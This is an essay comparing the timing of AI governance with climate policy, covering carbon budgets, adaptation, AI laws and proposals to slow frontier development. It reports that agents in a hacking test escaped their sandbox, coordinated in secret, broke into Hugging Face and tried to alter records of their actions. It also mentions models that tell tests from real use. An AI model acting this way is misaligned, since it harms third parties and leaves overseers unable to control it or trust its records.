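Climate change becomes harder to prevent mainly because carbon dioxide accumulates. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that every trillion tonnes emitted warms the world by about 0.45°C. At this year's expected emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes, each year of delay adds about 0.02°C of warming that will last for centuries.

A carbon budget gives a rough date for when it will be too late to meet a temperature limit. It is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit and have a given chance of staying within that limit. In 2019 Lenton and colleagues put the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C at about 500 billion tonnes, some 12 years of emissions at the time. They warned that thawing permafrost and dying forests could release 300 billion tonnes, leaving only five years. Emissions since then have used up nearly 300 billion tonnes of the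 budget. But the budgets for 1.6°C and 1.7°C are progressively larger, so when it is too late to stay within one limit, there is still time to stay within the next.

Some further warming is already hard to avoid. If governments held carbon dioxide in the air at its present level, temperatures would keep rising as the oceans slowly warmed. If emissions stopped, temperatures would probably stay roughly level for decades rather than fall. Emissions cannot stop at once because a coal plant may run for 40 years or more. Its owner can close it early at a loss, much as a company could give up AI it relies on.

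Tipping elements, the large natural systems that have tipping points, are harder to reverse. Lenton and colleagues thought the world might already be committed to about 10 metres of sea level rise from melting ice sheets. People could still influence how fast the water rises. At 1.5°C of warming the rise might take ten thousand years, but above 2°C it could take less than a thousand. So even if cutting emissions could no longer save the ice sheets, it would still give coastal cities more time.

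The worst climate case resembles a strict loss of control over AI. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) describes a risk that the planet crosses a threshold and then keeps warming even as people cut emissions. Lenton and colleagues acknowledge that some will find this highly speculative, but argue that its possible impact is too large to ignore, much as Raimi does about AI.

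### Which problem is less reversible?

Climate change may seem less reversible than AI, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot easily undo carbon emissions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company deactivated the internal prototype involved, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). Machines can take carbon dioxide out of the air, but at several hundred dollars a tonne, removing this year's emissions would cost more than $10 trillion.

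OpenAI could withdraw the prototype only because its weights were private. If the company had published them, shutting down all its data centres would not have stopped anyone else from running the model. Published weights are even harder to take back than carbon dioxide, since nobody can buy up and delete all the copies.

Carbon dioxide warms the planet whatever people do next, whereas a published model does harm only when someone uses it, and better defences can make an old model nearly harmless. However, a single release of a dangerous enough model could cause a disaster, while a single tonne of carbon dioxide does very little damage.

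So far, the effects of climate change are harder to reverse than those of AI. People have warmed the planet and have no affordable way to cool it quickly, but they could still undo most of what AI has changed. In the worst case, AI's effects might be just as irreversible, but the evidence for that case is much weaker.

AI differs more clearly from climate in how quickly a situation can become irreversible. Industrial countries took about two centuries to raise carbon dioxide to its present level, and scientists measured the rise for much of the past 70 years. A company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon and can't recall them afterward. This supports the claim that the time for effective action on some AI problems could end with little warning, but not that it has ended or is about to end for most of them.

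### What people can do after prevention fails

When prevention fails, society can still adapt. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and this harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three.

In the paper's running example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief learns less. If each measure halved the damage, together they would cut it to an eighth. But cheap AI also lets criminals send more emails, and sending eight times as many would cancel the gain.

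Adaptation therefore has its own time limits, and some are short. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Biology is less favourable because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. If dangerous biological abilities became publicly available before the factories and stockpiles were ready, adaptation would come too late for many people.

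This is why work since Bernardi and colleagues treats adaptation as an addition to prevention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing models for the worst possible misuse before release and for tools to trace harmful models afterwards, since nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. Adaptation helps least against a strict loss of control. If people gradually handed decisions to AI, they could still adjust laws and habits, but a permanent loss of control would leave them little chance to repair anything.

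Climate policy neglected adaptation for a long time. In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator and leading climate campaigner, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "ultimately a kind of laziness". *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that many campaigners saw adaptation as defeatism, and that Gore had changed his mind by 2008. Adaptation still receives only 27 percent of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Help came late in many of the places that needed it most, although the 27 percent share alone does not show that adaptation gets too little.

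*The Economics of Climate Adaptation* (2024) finds that politicians have used uncertainty about future warming and its costs to justify doing nothing, although people can often adapt well without precise forecasts. A city that floods every few years can improve its drains without knowing the temperature in 2080, and a bank can repair its software without knowing whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 or 2047.

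Neglecting adaptation would be a worse mistake for AI than for climate if prevention is likely to fail sooner. But if governments treat adaptation as a substitute for rules on developers, they may give up cheap ways of preventing harm while those still work.

### The Hugging Face incident

Governments also need a political opening to use the time they have, and the summer of 2026 seemed to offer one. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and set them to work separately. The agents built a makeshift message board and coordinated with one another. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to alter the records of their actions.

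According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for roughly a week. Still, people contained the agents and the damage was small, so the incident looks like a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale.

American lawmakers reacted within days. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading companies to build a shutdown switch and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The same day, according to Common Dreams, two other representatives proposed the Frontier Act, which would require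 independent evaluation of the most advanced models and prompt reports of serious incidents.

The bills then slowed. On 29 July Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate's commerce committee, postponed its work on AI legislation until September because senators could not agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In September ten members of the House called for immediate legislation and warned that "Congress may not receive another warning shot." But the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until after the midterms, and the speaker sent members home a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. That week Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax". By the end of the month the Senate talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

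Congress had often failed to regulate technology before. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and make it safer, but Congress did little in response, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. A bill to protect children online has also stalled repeatedly. An election calendar, a hostile president and a divided Senate would have held up most laws, so the failure in September can be explained without AI's speed.

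### Why crises pass

*Notes from the other existential risk* borrows a more general explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric. Rapid reform needs a crisis that destabilises the system, a movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old ones. Climate campaigners had plenty of ideas and many crises, including Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022, but for a long time they lacked a strong enough movement. After each disaster, shock gave way to arguments about what had happened, and then news coverage moved to other subjects. The same began to happen after the Hugging Face attack, when some people dismissed it as a test with the safeguards switched off.

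Krznaric's account is plausible but hard to test, because it is easy to decide after a movement fails that it was too weak. The ozone treaty suggests that timing matters too. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments had already agreed a first convention and substitutes for CFCs were within reach, so public alarm could help a process already under way. By contrast, American lawmakers were still drafting their AI bills in July 2026.

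The alarm lasted longer than the account predicts. In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and AI was a major issue in the November elections. By early December a group called Irreplaceable had started a campaign worth at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt frontier AI development. A movement of the kind Krznaric describes may be forming, although the campaign's funding doesn't show that many people will join.

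The election created a second opening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers and are eager to investigate AI companies. But some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdiction. According to the Associated Press, lawmakers had not agreed by early December on the main contents of a bill or on whether federal law should override state rules.

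Political openings recur, whereas some other chances to act are lost permanently. A side that does badly in an election can try again two years later, but it cannot recall a model that someone published in the meantime. The Centre for Future Generations fears that serious international cooperation may become possible only after an incident bad enough to force leaders to act. Cooperation that late could still work if people can contain the incident, as they did the one in July, but not if it is a permanent loss of control.

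Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. Lawmakers with a finished bill could use an opening that lasts only a few weeks. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about six months after the attack on Hugging Face. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind in hacking ability, by then they may hack about as well as the models OpenAI was selling in July.

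## Whether governments and companies can act in time

According to the time-pressure argument, institutions take decades to act at their usual pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. AI governance is now old enough for us to test this by comparing it with climate policy after the same number of years. So far, governments have set up scientific panels on AI, signed a treaty and passed laws.

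### Three years after Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They backed a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio but did not agree to limit anything. The review's interim report appeared in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

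The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but China did not. Governments that join promise to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like the 1992 climate convention, the treaty sets no measurable limits. It also exempts national security and lets each government decide how to apply its terms to private companies.

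The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Days later, most UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no power to make rules.

For climate, the table counts from both 1979, when scientists gave a usable warning in the Charney report, and 1988, when governments founded the IPCC. The warning at Bletchley came from governments, so 1988 is the closer match to it.

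| Step | Climate | Years after 1979 | Years after 1988 | AI | Years after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | IPCC, 1988 | 9 | 0 | UN panel, 2025 | 2 |
| First international assessment | IPCC report, 1990 | 11 | 2 | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 2 |
| First treaty | UN climate convention, 1992 | 13 | 4 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 1 |
| First binding national or regional rules | Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | 11 | 2 | EU rules for general-purpose models, 2025 | 2 |
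| First binding international limits in force | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 26 | 17 | None | 3 so far |

Climate policy looks far slower than AI governance if counted from 1979, but about as fast if counted from 1988, when the IPCC was founded. By 1991, the IPCC had published its first report, three Nordic countries were taxing carbon, and negotiators were drafting a convention. An observer at the time could reasonably have expected quick progress. The long delay came later, when governments tried to agree on binding cuts and then carry them out. AI governance has not reached that stage, so its quick start is weak evidence of how quickly it will finish.

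AI governance may have started no faster than climate governance did. In January 2015 Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI safe and beneficial. The Bletchley summit came almost nine years later, about as long as governments took to found the IPCC after the Charney report. But the letter was a much weaker warning than the Charney report, because it contained no estimate of the danger.

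The UN panel's preliminary report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that there is no technical way to guarantee that the most advanced systems will follow instructions. Savage Minds calls such findings accurate and "almost certainly useless", because the panel has no power to act on them, which is an old complaint about climate policy too. It argues that companies could act but will not give up their place in a race, campaigners want action but have few means to force it, and no government wants to go first. Savage Minds therefore urges people who care about AI to stop advising politicians and run for office themselves, aiming to control governments within the next decade.

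That plan would be too slow for any harm that arrives in the next few years. The complaint also leaves out what a panel can do when somebody has to respond to its findings. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists regularly assessed the ozone layer, and the members met to decide whether to tighten the treaty's limits, which they often did. The EU's AI Act has a modest version of this arrangement, in which a scientific panel can send the European Commission a formal alert about a dangerous general-purpose model, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer. The UN panel's findings go to a dialogue that has no power to demand anything.

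### The AI Act's moving dates

The AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timetable shows that the governance lag continues after a law is passed. The table gives times in calendar months from the Commission's proposal.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on its contents | 32 |
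| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk duties | 80 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into products | 88 |

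High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Their developers will have to check them for errors and bias, keep records and let people oversee them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to apply.

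The postponement adds 16 months, during which the time horizon of AI models would grow about fivefold at METR's long-run rate and about 22-fold at the latest rate. The amendment took only eight months, so European legislators can work quickly when a deadline is close and companies want the change. The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The same institutions can evidently pass a narrow rule with few opponents in about a year.

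The delay matters less for the dangers behind the time-pressure argument, because the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. Since August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, developers of the largest models have had to test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The postponed duties mostly concern harms that governments have more time to correct, because they build up as employers, banks and public offices adopt AI. But people whom a biased program rejects for a job in 2027 will have less protection than the law originally promised.

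### American states and Washington

Some American states have moved faster than the EU. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' law, which the governor signed on 6 July, takes effect at the same time. It also requires yearly independent audits, as the title of PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) indicates.

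California's law took effect 26 months after the Bletchley summit, whereas climate policy took 26 years to get from a scientific warning to binding international targets. The comparison makes AI governance look faster than it is, because a state law is easier to achieve than an international agreement. Still, California's law shows that a determined government can pass a first AI law in about two years.

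One state can also regulate companies outside its borders. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the developer is based. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are useful because recursive self-improvement could happen before a company releases anything.

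These laws are weak in other ways. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so they do not limit how capable a company's models can be. In New York the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties. The governance lag ends only when a rule changes behaviour, and publication alone may not change much. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate safety policy of its own.

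States have retreated too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department. The new law mainly requires companies to notify people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), one privacy group complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier AI bill passed a House committee with no votes against it, then died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to the senate's majority leader to oppose the bill. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a senator and plans to try again.

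In Washington, much of the argument has been about whether states should regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that several steps in the order had stalled by May 2026. Institutional delays, which often hold up new AI rules, had also held up this attempt to remove existing ones.

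In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have required the largest AI developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia objected in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A freeze would be less harmful if federal rules could change quickly during it, but Congress has not yet passed any.

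The pair introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Act, in July. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, and Lau and colleagues report that it would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Industry groups prefer one national standard. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many different rules could burden a small company, but a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue can meet the strictest reporting deadline everywhere.

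The fastest federal response was voluntary. On 29 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

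The AI governance measures adopted quickly so far have tended to be weak. The signatories agreed to the accord within weeks because, like the Paris Agreement, it required little of them. A limit on how capable a model may be would demand far more of developers, and no government has imposed one.

### A handful of developers

The best reason to expect faster progress on AI than on climate is that so few companies build frontier models. Hopkins contrasts a few thousand people at about five companies with the eight billion people whose emissions matter. Small groups find it easier to agree. If each party to a deal has a 90 percent chance of accepting it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 59 percent with five parties and only about 0.5 percent with 50. Regulators can also visit five companies, learn how each one works and notice when one stops reporting. The small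 number of CFC producers helped the Montreal Protocol in the same way.

But AI governance may need every one of those parties. Emissions add up, so if a country that produces 1 percent of them refuses to cut, the others can still achieve almost all of their goal. A dangerous AI system does its damage even if only one developer builds it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant decides the result for everyone. The number of developers is also likely to grow as training gets cheaper.

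The argument also applies only to rules for developers. Adapting society to AI depends on hospitals, banks and millions of other organisations, so in that respect AI governance looks more like climate policy.

Specialised chips are another point of control, because developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, supply them. But those companies also have the money and the motive to get controls loosened. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. In November the government also had to deal with a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data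 centres.

Oil companies also had a financial motive to resist limits. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once it could sell substitutes, but frontier AI developers have no safer product that would earn them as much. They also expect AI to bring enormous benefits. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people would die who could have been saved if AI were held back, which makes restraint harder to defend than closing a coal plant when solar power costs less.

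Rivalry between the United States and China makes it even harder for governments to act in time. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump justified the December 2025 order partly by the need to keep pace with China. When he signed the accord in September, he predicted a winner and a loser and "probably not" a second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Countries that hesitated over Kyoto feared for their industries, but a government that believes Trump's description of AI would also fear for its security and would want more proof that the other side was keeping its promises.

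Such proof is hard to provide for AI because nobody agrees on what to measure, whereas inspectors could count tonnes of CFCs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). But he admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Unsettled science would therefore hold back an AI treaty more than it held back the Kyoto Protocol, because governments could already estimate each country's emissions for Kyoto.

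The few-actors argument is still strong for some measures. A duty to report incidents works even if one developer refuses, because regulators learn from the rest. A requirement to secure model weights also works to some extent, since each model that stays private is one fewer for criminals to steal. Other rules, such as a cap on capability, lose most of their value if one actor refuses, so they depend on the few actors trusting one another.

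### Slowing the technology

Companies and governments can also lengthen *T*, the time until the window for action closes, by slowing AI down. In September 2026 Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could put extra time to good use. He thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

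*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law impedes such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted the companies to begin before legislators did, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

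The evaluators matter most for timing because they let companies check on one another, which gives each less reason to fear that a rival is secretly racing ahead. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and OpenAI followed. thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

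Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Each estimate is the median of a wide range from the group's model of AI progress.

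| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay. They could improve existing AI models and prepare better methods for the training run, which would make up for most of the lost time.

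A waiting period works differently because it applies again to each generation of models. If there are *n* generations, each waits *w* days, and research with the older model runs at a share *v* of the speed it would have had with the new one, the total delay is roughly

*n* × *w* × (1 − *v*)

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated this delay for six generations with a 14-day wait for each. He assumed that all progress stops during the wait (*v* is zero) and got 84 days. If research with the older model continues at five sixths of full speed, the delay falls to 14 days, which matches Lifland's estimate for a superhuman AI researcher. The five-sixths figure is only an illustration, but it shows why the two calculations differ so much.

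The formula also implies that waiting periods have the advantage of slowing AI most when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous, without anyone having to predict when that will be. If a new model is barely better at research than the old one, *v* is close to 1 and the company loses almost nothing by waiting. If the new model would greatly speed up research, *v* is small and the wait holds back nearly all of that acceleration.

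Even the longer wait would add little time compared with how long lawmaking takes. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small, assumptions he calls generous. It would still add at most five months to *T*, while the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties added 16 months to *d*, the time needed to bring a working rule into force. Five months would be enough for a company to study a new model or for Congress to finish a bill that was nearly ready, but not enough to negotiate a treaty.

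Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed Amodei's proposed speed to 85. He thinks a company that might destroy the world must take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its rivals do. The argument is persuasive for someone who shares his estimate of the danger, but someone who thinks catastrophe is far less likely would need to know how much good stopping would do before asking a company to give up its work.

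On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to cross certain levels of capability until people can understand and monitor AI better. He thinks time is short because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

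Such limits could provide much more time than a waiting period, because a developer without adequate safeguards would have to stop. OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law. But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. Without those details, nobody can estimate how long the limits would delay AI development.

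### What rivals would gain

The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors will not. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Their release shows how little one company's restraint slows the industry, though it doesn't prove that Google took advantage of the pause, because the models must have been in preparation before it began.

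Amodei describes the American laboratories as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if the leading company stopped completely, the next one would reach the same point within a few months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would get there in perhaps a year. Neither would reliably provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A report described by Fudan University reaches a similar conclusion and proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together, with checks on whether they have stopped.

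The ceiling could be too low, because developers who are behind learn from those in front, by copying their methods or training on their models' answers, and might slow down without a leader to follow. For this reason, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Chip restrictions could also widen the gap. Amodei supports three bills to tighten them, one of which, in its latest version, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That might allow more time for a domestic slowdown, but it could also make the Chinese government less willing to join a slowdown.

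Slowing down may also hurt a company less than it fears. On the day Anthropic announced its delay and waiting period, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors would probably react differently to a company that lost customers for a year. Still, they did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster. Amodei calls those six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate. If the delay hardly slows Anthropic's research, it can't reduce the company's technical lead much, though selling the next model later may cost it revenue.

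Other critics fear regulators more than rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could block it. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that shut out newcomers. New York's law partly addresses this second worry, since its heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue and a new company could grow for years before they apply. The worry about officials is harder to address. Amodei wants a defined legal process for blocking a model, but Lifland thinks officials will still have to make contested judgements, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks reliably.

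Lifland and Amodei disagree most about China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

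This plan risks part of that lead for a chance of agreement, and nobody has good evidence of how large that chance is. When the Chinese president visited Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments contain an accident, but it would not oblige either to slow down.

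## The case for waiting to learn more

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early, because researchers could have learned too little from the models of that time. Laws may also come too early. Even a government that accepts that time is short might do better to wait if it would learn enough in the meantime to write a much better rule.

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in a 1980 book on the social control of technology that while a technology is young, people can easily change its course but can't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they do know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow." Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people cite this dilemma far more often than they discuss Collingridge's answers to it. These included favouring decisions that people can cheaply correct and keeping several options open,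 for instance by relying on many small installations instead of a few huge ones.

Fossil fuels fit the dilemma well. In 1850 countries could have avoided depending on coal but had no reason to, and by 1979 they had a reason but their economies ran on fossil fuels. Proponents of the time-pressure argument stress that control gets harder with time, while critics stress how little anyone knows at the start.

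The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it does find that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. If this continues, a government could wait a year for better evidence and end up with test results it trusts less.

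### Ramps, early cuts and insurance

Climate economists have argued about the same choice. William Nordhaus, who built some of the first models linking the economy and the climate, favoured small emissions cuts at first and much larger ones later, when people would be richer and technology better. In a 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern argued that emissions had to start falling almost at once, by about 3 percent a year, at a cost of about 1 percent of GDP.

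Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced most of this disagreement to the interest rate at which each side discounted future losses. Economists often calculate that rate as

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

where *δ* measures how much less people value well-being just because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern's figures (0.1 percent, 1.3 percent and 1) give a rate of 1.4 percent. The figures that Weitzman thought most economists would accept (2 percent, 2 percent and 2) give 6 percent. Over a century, a given loss counts for about a hundred times less at 6 percent than at 1.4 percent. If a country spends 1 percent of GDP now to prevent a loss of 5 percent of GDP in a hundred years, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost on Stern's figures but only about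 a tenth of the cost on the others.

The choice of discount rate hardly matters for a danger that is only a few years away. A loss five years from now keeps 93 percent of its weight at Stern's rate and 74 percent at the higher one. If the danger from AI really is that close, discounting gives little reason for a slow start, even to someone who favoured a slow start on climate because of it. The hope of learning more later is still a reason to wait.

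Weitzman rejected Stern's interest rate but thought Stern might be right to want early action, because cutting emissions also insures against a small chance of catastrophe. He put the chance of more than 6°C of warming in a century at roughly 3 percent, and thought nobody knew how bad that would be.

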